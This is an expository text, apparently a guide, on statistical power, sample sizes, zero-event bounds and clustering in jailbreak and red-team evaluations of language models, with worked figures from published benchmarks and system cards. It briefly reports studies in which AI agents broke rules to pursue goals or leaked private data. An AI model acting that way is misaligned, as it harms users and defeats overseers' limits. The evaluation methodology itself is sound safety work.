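If new training cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 7%, a test with 400 prompts may not detect the change. Even if both versions of the model answer the same prompts and 7% of the outcomes change, the chance of a significant result is only about 62%. Evaluators can calculate this chance before testing with a power analysis, which can also show how many prompts they need to detect a given change, or how small a change they can detect with a given number of prompts. The figures below assume independent prompts and a judge that makes no mistakes. Related prompts and judging errors usually require a larger test.

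### What to decide first

The developer has to settle six things before calculating anything:

- **The claim:** prompts of this kind break the new version less often than the old one.
- **The old rate:** 10%, from earlier tests.
- **The smallest change worth detecting:** 3 percentage points.
- **The false-positive rate:** 5%, in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction.
- **The power:** 80%.
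- **The design:** whether both versions get the same prompts, and how many responses to collect for each.

The claim should be defined before choosing the sample size, because a larger sample cannot fix a comparison between rates that were measured differently, such as one version's rate under a lenient judge and another's under a strict one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often fail for this reason.

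The smallest change worth detecting should depend on what the developer would do about it. If a 1-point drop would not affect any decision, the test does not need to be large enough to detect it. Using the change measured in an earlier, smaller test instead is risky, because significant results from small tests tend to exaggerate the true change.

### Separate prompts for each version

Suppose each version gets its own random sample of *n* prompts. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the gap is

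√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*)

A gap counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over many repeated tests, the observed gaps form a bell curve centred on the true gap, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For 80% power, the true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ equal to that and solving for *n* gives the number of prompts per version:

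*n* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *z*ₐ is 1.96 and *z*ᵦ is 0.84, so the first factor is 7.85. For 90% power, *z*ᵦ is 1.28, which raises every sample size by about a third.

| Old rate | New rate | Prompts per version | Expected successes, old version | Expected successes, new version |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 7% | 1,353 | 135 | 95 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 903 | 45 | 23 |
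| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 | 47 | 24 |

The rate halves in each of the last three rows, but the expected numbers of successful attacks hardly change from row to row. To show that a rate has halved, an evaluator needs roughly 47 successes against the old version and 24 against the new one. When *p* is small, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to *p*, so halving *p* makes the bracket in the formula about 1.5*p* and the denominator *p*²/4. This makes *n* about 47/*p*, so an attack that succeeds a tenth as often needs ten times as many prompts.

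This applies to proportional changes. A drop of 3 percentage points is easier to detect from a low starting rate. For example, detecting a drop from 5% to 2% takes only about 585 prompts per version. But a rate of 1% can't fall by 3 points, so tests of very safe models have to detect small absolute changes.

### The same prompts for both versions

When both versions get the same prompts, the calculation depends on the discordant share *d*, the proportion of prompts that break one version but not the other. With each prompt scored 1, −1 or 0 as in the earlier paired analysis, the scores have a variance of *d* − *δ*² if the true drop is *δ*, and of *d* if there is no drop. The significance threshold uses the variance without a drop and the power uses the variance with one, so

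*n* = (*z*ₐ√*d* + *z*ᵦ√(*d* − *δ*²))²/*δ*²

Kotawala uses this formula, known as McNemar–Connor, for leaderboards. If 7% of prompts jailbreak only one of the two versions, detecting a drop in jailbreak rate from 10% to 7% takes about 608 prompts. That is less than half the 1,353 needed per version when each version is tested on a separate sample. McNemar's exact test needs a few per cent more prompts.

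The old and new rates do not determine the answer, because *d* can vary widely for the same pair of rates:

| Discordant share | Prompts needed to detect a 3-point drop | Smallest change that 400 prompts detect, in points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 259 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 434 | 3.1 |
| 7% | 608 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 870 | 4.4 |
| 15.6% | 1,358 | 5.5 |

In the top row, the new version fixes some weaknesses and introduces none. In the bottom row, the two versions' failures are unrelated, so testing both on the same prompts does not reduce the number of prompts needed.

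The last column comes from solving the formula for *δ*. Since *δ*² is much smaller than *d*, the minimum detectable effect is close to 2.80 × √(*d*/*n*). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, applies this to 200 questions. Two ways of choosing video frames gave different outcomes on 35 of them, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 8.3 points. Another kind of change to the system altered the outcome on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. A 3.0-point gain from that change is therefore more informative, according to the audit, than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection.

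An observed gap smaller than the minimum detectable effect can still be significant. With 400 prompts and 7% discordance, any observed gap above about 2.6 points is significant, but a true drop of 2.6 points would produce a significant gap only about half the time.

Very small test sets can detect only large changes, because the exact test needs at least six changes in the same direction to reach significance. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) compared ways of controlling AI agents on 60 tasks per benchmark, so no observed gap below six tasks, or 10 points, could be significant. If a controller truly improved 5% of tasks and harmed none, a 60-task sample would show six or more improvements only 7.9% of the time, and 80% power would take 157 tasks. *Qistas* (2026), a test of whether models treat groups fairly, did this calculation in advance and raised the number of paired refusal prompts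 from 30 to 50. Even then, it could detect a 3-to-1 imbalance in refusals only if about 30 of the 50 pairs were discordant.

### Guessing how often outcomes will change

Developers have to guess the discordant share before the test, and guessing too low leaves the test with less power than planned. A developer who plans for 5% will run 434 prompts to get 80% power. If the true share is 7%, the power is only 66%, and if it is 10%, the power is 51%.

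A pilot can estimate the share of discordant prompts, but a small one does so imprecisely. If 7 of 100 pilot prompts are discordant, the Wilson interval for the true share runs from 3.4% to 13.7%. Detecting a 3-point drop could then take anywhere from about 300 to 1,200 prompts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a margin to any sample size estimated from a pilot.

Earlier comparisons can also help predict discordance. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) looked at 144 systems submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. How often two systems agreed on the development questions had a correlation of 0.99 with how often they agreed on the test questions. A developer could use the discordance between its last two releases, provided that the next change to the model is of a similar kind. The benchmark's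 difficulty is a poor guide to discordance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that compressing a model typically changed the outcome on 14.0% of MMLU questions but only 4.8% of GPQA questions, although GPQA is harder.

The developer can also correct a bad guess partway through. In *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026) devised a method for a trial of two glaucoma operations in children. After the first stage, the researchers count the discordant pairs without looking at which operation did better in each, and use the count to decide how many more patients to recruit. This does not raise the false-positive rate, because if the operations are equally good, each one is equally likely to do better in any discordant pair, however many pairs there are.

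In their simulations, the first look came after 30 patients, and power stayed at about 84% whether the true discordant share was 17.5%, 20% or 30%. The method recruited more patients than necessary. At the lowest share it recruited an average of 68 extra patients, when 52 would have been enough if the researchers had known the true share. Seven of every eight discordant pairs favoured the better operation in every simulation. A developer looking for a fixed 3-point drop in jailbreak rate has a harder problem, because a higher discordant share also makes the split of discordant pairs more even.

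For a jailbreak test, a script could report only how many of the first 200 prompts changed outcome between versions. It has to hide the direction of the changes, because a developer who watches the gap in jailbreak rates and keeps adding prompts until it becomes significant will eventually get a significant result even if the versions are equally safe.

### More prompts or more responses

Miller gives a more general formula for paired comparisons, which covers partial credit and repeated responses:

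*n* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² × (*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K*₁ + *σ*₂²/*K*₂)/*δ*²

Here *ω*² is the variance across items of the gap between the models, *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the two models' response variances, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ are their numbers of responses per item.

In his first worked example, Miller assumes no response variance and an *ω*² of 1/9. Detecting a gap of 3 points then requires 969 questions, from which he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. In his second example, a benchmark has 198 questions and each model has a response variance of 1/6. Collecting ten responses per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

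Both examples seem to contain an error. Miller assumes that each model's item variance is 1/12 and that the correlation between them is 0.5. The item variance of the gap is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24, or 1/12, not 1/9. With that value, the first answer falls to about 727 questions. In the second example, repeated responses still nearly halve the detectable gap, from 12.9 points to 6.8. The formula is unaffected.

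An earlier section gave an example close to the jailbreak test, with an item variance of 0.012 for the gap between versions and a response variance of 0.03 for each version. With one response per prompt, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 628 prompts. With five responses per prompt, it takes about 210 prompts but around 1,050 responses from each version. Using fewer prompts and more responses is often worthwhile when experts write the attacks by hand.

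### Power when the list is fixed

If the claim concerns only the 400 listed prompts, adding a 401st changes the claim instead of making the test more powerful. Only more responses to the same prompts can help, and *ω*² drops out of the formula. The table shows the smallest change that 400 prompts can detect with 80% power, using the variances from the last example:

| Responses per prompt | Claim about similar prompts, in points | Claim about these 400 prompts, in points |
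|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

For similar prompts, the detectable change levels off at about 1.5 points, because even unlimited responses leave the item variance. For the fixed list there is no such floor. The developer can choose the change that matters and solve for the number of responses:

*K* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² × (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)/(*nδ*²)

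Detecting a 1-point change in the fixed-set score requires a *K* of 11.8, so 12 responses per prompt from each version would be enough. This assumes that the developer compares the average rates using the fixed-set standard error. If each version always gives the same answer to a given prompt, there is nothing for a power analysis to calculate.

Identifying which prompts break a model takes more responses per prompt than estimating the average jailbreak rate. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each harmful prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, under varying random seeds and temperatures. A single response disagreed with the majority verdict on about 7.5% of prompts, and the study recommends at least three responses per prompt. In the running example, a similar share of prompts (7%, or 28 prompts) changed outcome, so the change is weak evidence that any one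 of them was fixed or newly broken.

### Safety benchmarks and rare failures

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight existing safety test sets to detect a fall in the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. None reached 80%. The figures for four of them were:

| Test set | Prompts | Power |
|---|---:|---:|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
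| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

With AdvBench's 520 prompts per version, the standard error of the gap is √(0.014875/520), or 0.53 points, so a true gap of 0.5 points is 0.93 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed gap of 1.64 standard errors, and the chance of exceeding that is about 24%, close to Kaur's simulated result. A two-sided test would have a power of only about 15%. Power is low because the old version would produce only about five harmful responses and the new one two or three.

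These calculations assume separate prompts for each version. Evaluators normally give both versions the same prompts, which can greatly increase power if the test set is large enough. If the new version fixes half of the successful attacks and introduces no new weaknesses, an exact paired test has 80% power with about 1,580 prompts and about 95% with 2,100. AdvBench would still be far too small, because only 2.6 of its prompts would change outcome on average, and a significant result requires at least six.

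Kaur acknowledges that the 1% rate is an assumption, because published estimates for leading models are sparse, and that the test sets measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The audit is more useful as a guide to sample sizes than as a ranking of benchmarks. At a starting rate of 8%, half of the sets had enough power to detect a halving of the rate. Kaur also points out that putting an upper limit on one model's rate takes fewer prompts than detecting a difference between two models.

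Comparisons between successive models have the same problem, even when the measured rates are higher. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measured how often AI agents broke rules in pursuit of a goal. The rate was 35.4% for one large Qwen model and 28.8% for its successor. The paper describes this 6.6-point drop as within sampling noise. By the unpaired formula, detecting a change of that size would take more than 700 scenarios per version.

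### Why small tests exaggerate

Language researchers had this problem before anyone measured jailbreak rates. Card and colleagues found that on the three smallest tests in GLUE, then a popular set of language-understanding tests, the average improvement researchers claimed was well below what the test could reliably detect. On one of these, MRPC, which has 1,725 items, the average claimed gain was 0.63 points and the minimum detectable effect was 1.62 points.

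When power is low, researchers miss real improvements and overestimate the ones they find. Card and colleagues simulated a 500-item test of two models that agree on 90% of items and truly differ by 2 percentage points. The test had about 25% power, and when it found a significant difference, the observed gap was on average 1.9 times the true one. With 2,000 items, power rose to nearly 80% and the observed gap fell to 1.1 times the true one.

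The same could happen in the running example if the true drop were only 1 point, with 7% of prompts discordant. A test with 400 prompts would then reach significance about 12% of the time, because the observed gap has to exceed 2.6 points. The significant drops would average about 3.2 points, more than three times the true drop, and roughly one significant result in 35 would show a rise instead of a drop. The developer's observed 3-point drop could be such an overestimate or could reflect a real 3-point drop. The p-value cannot be used to distinguish the two, but testing on a fresh set of prompts could help.

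### One-sided tests

A one-sided test looks for a change in only one direction. At the 5% level, this lowers *z*ₐ from 1.96 to 1.64, which reduces the required sample by about 21%. If each version is tested on separate prompts, detecting a drop from 10% to 7% takes 1,066 prompts per version instead of 1,353.

A one-sided test for improvement needs fewer prompts, but it cannot show that the new version is worse. In the benchmark of rule-breaking agents, the rate went up in four of nine successor models and down in the other five. A developer who chooses the direction after seeing the results also doubles the false-positive rate, to 10%. A two-sided test is the better default unless the developer would respond to a deterioration exactly as they would to no change.

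### Showing that a new version is no worse

Developers often make a model faster or cheaper and want to know that the change has not weakened its safeguards. A non-significant difference does not establish that. If the new version's jailbreak rate is 2 percentage points higher, 7% of prompts are discordant and the test uses 100 prompts, the test would miss the increase about 89% of the time. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) distinguishes a rule that blocks an upgrade only when a test detects harm from one that requires evidence that any harm is small. Under the first rule, a developer can make approval easier by testing fewer prompts.

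The appropriate method is a non-inferiority test. The developer sets a margin, the largest increase in the attack success rate it would tolerate. The null hypothesis is that the increase is at least that large. The new version passes if the one-sided upper confidence limit on the increase is below the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes this test for two models evaluated on the same data.

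Suppose that 14 of the 400 prompts break only the old version and another 14 break only the new one. The observed rates are identical, but the standard error is 1.3 points, so the 95% upper limit on the increase is 2.2 points. With a margin of 2 points, the new version would fail the test despite a perfect tie. If the true rates are equal, the number of prompts needed is about

*n* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² × *d*/margin²

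With *z*ₐ at 1.64 and *d* at 7%, a 2-point margin needs about 1,082 prompts for 80% power, and a 1-point margin needs four times as many. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a stricter rule based on an ordinary two-sided 95% interval, which would raise the number for the 2-point margin to about 1,374. If the developer expects the new version to be 1 point better, the expected difference is 3 points from the 2-point margin, and about 480 prompts are enough at the usual one-sided level.

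An equivalence test needs a larger sample than a non-inferiority test because it also has to rule out a large improvement. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* says that showing a compressed model is within 2 points of the original, with 80% power, takes 2,164 questions for MMLU and 749 for GPQA. Those figures match the non-inferiority formula. When the true difference is zero, an equivalence test with that many questions has only about 60% power, because it can fail on either side. Reaching 80% would take about 3,000 questions for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA.

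The developer has to set the margin before seeing the data, or they could pick one that the result satisfies. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a margin of 2 points in advance and advises a smaller one where mistakes have serious consequences. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used the same margin to test whether the software wrapped around a model changes the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Only 4 of 12 comparisons met the standard for equivalence. For one type of software, the overall difference was statistically significant but still small enough to count as equivalent, which can happen because a large test can detect differences smaller than the margin.

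A margin of 2 points may be far too wide for rare failures. If the old version fails on 1% of prompts, that margin would allow the rate to nearly triple. A margin of half a point would be more sensible, but it needs 16 times as many prompts if the share of discordant prompts stays the same.

### Power calculated after the test

Power calculated from the observed gap, or "observed power", adds no information to the p-value, because both follow from the size of the gap in standard errors. In the running example, the gap of 3 points is 2.27 standard errors by the large-sample test, which gives an observed power of 62%. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, and a non-significant result always has less, so low observed power cannot explain why a test failed to find a difference.

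The developer at the start of this section also got 62% from the same arithmetic. That figure was useful because the developer had chosen the 3 points, while there was still time to add prompts, as the change the test should be able to detect.

*Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether computer-using agents leak private information, reports both kinds of calculation. With 117 cases, the study could reliably detect differences of 11.7 points in leakage rates, so it might have missed smaller ones. It also reports "retrospective power" above 0.997 for its four main comparisons, but this adds no information beyond the very small p-values that such large gaps produce. After a test, a confidence interval is more informative than retrospective power. In the running example, the interval is 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the data are compatible with a trivial improvement and with one that more than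 halves the old rate.

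## What zero or few successful attacks can show

Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier on Anthropic's Fable 5 model blocked one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". A developer could support such a claim at 95% confidence with 299 independent attempts, if the classifier blocked them all. Detecting a halving of the jailbreak rate from 1% to 0.5% with separate samples requires far more, at 4,670 prompts per version.

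### The zero-event bound

If each attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If no attack succeeds on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce no successes less than 5% of the time.

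The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read of a zero complication rate or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. They advised using it for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%.

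The limit is one-sided. Software that reports a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval will give an upper limit of 0.71% for 520 prompts with no successful attacks, because the interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.

A few successes raise the limit quickly. With 400 prompts, the one-sided limits are:

| Successful attacks | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0.75% |
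| 1 | 0.25% | 1.18% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 1.57% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 1.93% |

A developer who wants to rule out a 1% success rate while allowing one successful attack needs 473 prompts instead of 299, and has to choose between the two plans in advance. If the developer starts with 299 prompts and adds another 174 only if exactly one attack succeeds, a model with a true rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time.

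The bound also works for a fixed list of prompts when the model's responses vary. The formula assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success, which is the case where zero successes are most likely for a given average rate. If the chances differ between prompts, the bound is cautious. If the responses never vary, the count is exact for that list and no bound is necessary.

### How often an unsafe model passes

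Suppose a developer certifies a model whenever all *n* attacks in a test fail. A model with a harmful rate of *p* will pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Kaur calls such a pass false certification.

| True rate | Passes 520 prompts | Passes 2,100 prompts | Passes 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to hold this below 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
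| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

If no attacks succeed, AdvBench is therefore large enough to rule out a 1% rate but much too small to rule out 0.1%. The chance that a model with no successful attacks has a 0.1% rate also depends on how plausible that rate was before the test, so the 59.4% does not measure it.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur measures the strength of a result by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The first hypothesis is that attacks succeed at a rate *p*, and the second is that they succeed at half that rate. For a clean result the ratio is

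((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. With 520 prompts, the figures are:

| | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | 0.54% | 59.4% |
| Chance of a clean result at the lower rate | 7.4% | 77.1% |
| Likelihood ratio for a clean result | 0.073 | 0.77 |
| Likelihood ratio for exactly one success | 0.15 | 1.54 |

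After seeing no successful attacks, someone who began with even odds between success rates of 1% and 0.5% should put the probability of the higher rate at about 7%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that probability only from 50% to 44%, because the expected number of successes is about a half or a quarter, and zero is unsurprising either way. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is roughly *e* to the power −*np*/2, where *n* is the number of prompts and *p* is the higher rate, so rates one tenth as high require ten times as many prompts for the same shift.

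Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift that a single result can produce within a testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if *p* is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. Nobody has good estimates of how rare the most catastrophic harms are, so it is unclear which of them are that rare.

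One successful attack multiplies the clean-result ratio by about two, because each prompt is twice as likely to produce a success at a rate of *p* as at half of *p*. With 520 prompts and *p* = 0.1%, a single success shifts the odds by a factor of 1.54 towards the higher rate, while a clean result, with no successes, shifts them by a factor of 1.30 towards the lower one. For *n* prompts, one success is stronger evidence than a clean result whenever *p* is below about 0.69/*n*, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts.

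Kaur adds that above this rate zero successes is the stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.4 at a rate of 1%. The two results do not conflict at 1%. Even one success favours the lower rate there, because the higher rate would produce about five successes and the lower rate between two and three.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. Kaur again assumes the harm rates, and also chooses to compare with half the rate. Comparing 0.1% with zero would give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77.

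Whether a shift is large enough to act on depends on the prior odds and on how much worse one error is than the other. If releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds of the higher rate are 1/*L* or less. With *L* at 100 and even prior odds, the likelihood ratio has to be 0.01 or less, which requires 915 prompts without a successful attack if the higher rate is 1%, and 9,204 if it is 0.1%. With prior odds of 1 to 10 for the higher rate, the developer would need only 458 or 4,602. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the developer could release the model without testing it, so anyone relying on this rule should have to justify their prior odds.

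*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that even supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no events have occurred. After 520 prompts with no successful attacks, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 0.19%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives 0.10%. The article recommends using all the available information to form the prior, and being candid rather than conservative.

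Conservative limits can mislead when people use them in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because it can compound pessimism when people combine risks and can lead to incoherent comparisons between options. Suppose that a benchmark has ten categories of 52 prompts each and all 520 attacks fail. The upper limit for each category is 5.6%, so the average of the ten limits is also 5.6%, although the limit for the average rate is 0.57%. If no attack succeeds in 2,100 prompts on an old version or in 400 on a new one, their limits are 0.14% and 0.75%, and the new version looks five times worse only because the developer tested it less.

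### From three successes to none

Suppose that 3 of 400 prompts broke the old version and none broke the new one. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25.

The result is also poor evidence that the rate has halved. Suppose successes are rare and independent. If the rate had halved, each success would have a two-thirds chance of falling on the old version, so all three would fall there about 30% of the time. If nothing had changed, this would happen 12.5% of the time. The result is therefore only 2.4 times as likely under a halving as under no change.

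Treating the old rate as exactly 0.75% overstates the evidence that the rate has fallen. That figure is an estimate from 3 successes in 400 runs, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from about 0.2% to 2.2%. At a rate of 0.75%, the chance of no successful attacks on 400 prompts is 4.9%, just below the conventional 5% cut-off. At 0.2%, it is about 45%.

### Exact counts in developers' reports

Readers can calculate these limits only if developers publish the number of successes and the number of trials. Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025. Only one result had an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate, and no document reported how strongly outcomes were correlated. Kaur describes the review as preliminary.

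Even exact counts can be ambiguous. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that the rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive responses, and readers cannot calculate that rate from the published figures.

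More recent practice is mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives exact counts for several tests. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information on 2 of 200 queries. Both were among the 100 "dual-use" queries, which also have legitimate purposes. The attacker failed on all 100 plainly harmful queries, so the upper limit on its success rate for those is about 3%.

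Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 300 prompts that broke its rules on elections and reported a harmless rate of 99.67%, with a margin of 0.66 percentage points. This rate corresponds to one failure. Several earlier models scored 100%, and Anthropic gave no margin for them, although zero failures in 300 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.99%. For the model with one failure, the reported margin gives the same upper limit of 0.99%, but the exact one-sided limit is about 1.6%.

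Anthropic does not report how many prompts it used for its main result on harmful requests, a harmless rate of 94.67% with a margin of 0.73 points. By the usual formula, that margin implies about 3,600 independent responses. The margin for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, implies more than 50,000. A reader cannot tell whether Anthropic used more prompts for Opus 5 or repeated each one more times.

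Whether a test found zero successes can also depend on how success is defined. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, sent over 6,500 requests and obtained no working end-to-end exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions its testers obtained one by combining Fable 5.1's output with help from a less capable model. Applying the rule of three to the 6,500 requests would give an upper limit of 0.05%. That limit would be wrong even if only exploits from Fable 5.1 alone counted as successes, because requests within a session build on one another and so are not independent trials.

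How much a missing request count matters depends on the claim. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 25 independent requests per model would be enough to detect a change that large, so the improvement is easy to believe even without the exact number. Calculating an upper limit on Astra's 8.5% non-refusal rate does require that number.

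Tests by outsiders are often documented even less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that developers' system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods.

### From test prompts to deployment

The zero-event bound applies to prompts like those in the test. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking test prompts to real ones, a test with no successful attacks puts no upper bound on harm in deployment. For example, a model might fail on one kind of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all real use.

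Kaur also compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average vocabulary similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. This is weak evidence about whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, since most of those users were not attempting any. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

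More prompts of the same kind would not close this gap. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems with simulated conversations, points out that situations an audit's design leaves out cannot affect its rate. The usual upper limits on the success rate are also too low when prompts are related.

Attackers can also try many times. Zero successes on 520 prompts is compatible with a success rate of 0.57% per attempt, and 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly include a success.

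For tasks with several steps, the risk depends on how much progress the attacker loses when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must complete four steps in order. Evaluators start it at each step ten times, and all 40 attempts fail. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that claim for only 10 attempts.

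Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in deployment than it was in the test, whatever has happened before that step. The 40 failures do not test this assumption.

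## Related prompts, repeated attempts and judge errors

The sample size calculations so far treat every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 400 attack prompts in the running example come from 40 templates, each filled in with ten different harmful requests. If the new version resists one role-play template, it will probably resist most of the ten prompts that use it. The 400 prompts then provide more evidence than 40 independent prompts would, but less than 400 would.

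### The design effect

Let each outcome have variance σ², and let *ρ* be the correlation between two outcomes from the same template. Outcomes from different templates are independent. With *n* prompts in groups of *m*, each prompt shares its template with *m* − 1 others, so the variance of the number of successes is *n* variances of σ² plus *n*(*m* − 1) covariances of *ρ*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the success rate:

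(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The second factor is the design effect, and *n* divided by the design effect is the effective sample size. With a group size *m* of 10 and a correlation *ρ* of 0.1, which Kaur uses as an example of modest clustering, the design effect is 1.9. The 400 prompts are equivalent to about 211 independent ones, and the standard error of the old version's 10% rate rises from 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4.

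In a comparison of two versions, *ρ* is the correlation between their differences on related prompts. If *ρ* is also 0.1 here, the drop from 40 successful attacks to 28 is 1.65 standard errors instead of 2.28. The p-value rises from 0.02 to about 0.10, so the improvement is no longer significant.

The effective sample size is less reliable when no attack succeeds. It matches the variance of the rate, but an upper limit after zero successes depends on the probability of seeing no successes, which clustering changes by a different amount than it changes the variance. Kaur therefore recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own success probability drawn from a Beta distribution. Suppose 520 prompts come in 52 groups of ten, with *ρ* at 0.1, and none succeeds. The 95% upper limit is 0.57% if the prompts are independent and 0.82% under the beta-binomial model. Using the effective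 sample size of 274 in the ordinary formula gives 1.09%, which is too cautious here.

Evaluators seldom know *ρ* in advance, but they can estimate its effect from the results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take every pair of items in the same group, multiply their deviations from the average score, and add these products to the usual variance. If related items tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error bar widens. Miller applied the method to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks (the last column is the square of the ratio between the two standard errors):

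| Benchmark | What related items share | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Design effect |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DROP | A reading passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | A mathematics problem, in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | A reading passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 |

Attack sets can be far more clustered than this. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested filters that try to detect harmful requests even when a jailbreak disguises them. One of its test sets, BET, applies 843 combinations of attack techniques to just ten harmful requests and one harmless one. Roughly 8,200 of its 9,069 prompts are harmful, but with a design effect of about 53, they provide only as much statistical information as about 155 independent prompts.

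The correlation behind that figure is only about 0.06, but it has a large effect because each prompt shares its request with more than 800 others. Waibl and colleagues' own set applies nine kinds of attack to each of 620 harmful requests. Its median design effect is 1.8, which implies a correlation of about 0.1. That is higher than in BET, but the groups of related prompts are much smaller.

Waibl and colleagues compared the five filters with the highest detection rates. All ten pairs differed significantly when they treated the prompts as independent, but only eight did when they allowed for prompts that share a request. The other two gaps were 1.3 and 0.9 percentage points, averaged over four test sets. The harmless BET prompts are an extreme case of this sharing, because they all disguise the same sentence. No number of them can show how false alarms vary between sentences, so the paper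 gives no error bar for BET's false-alarm rate.

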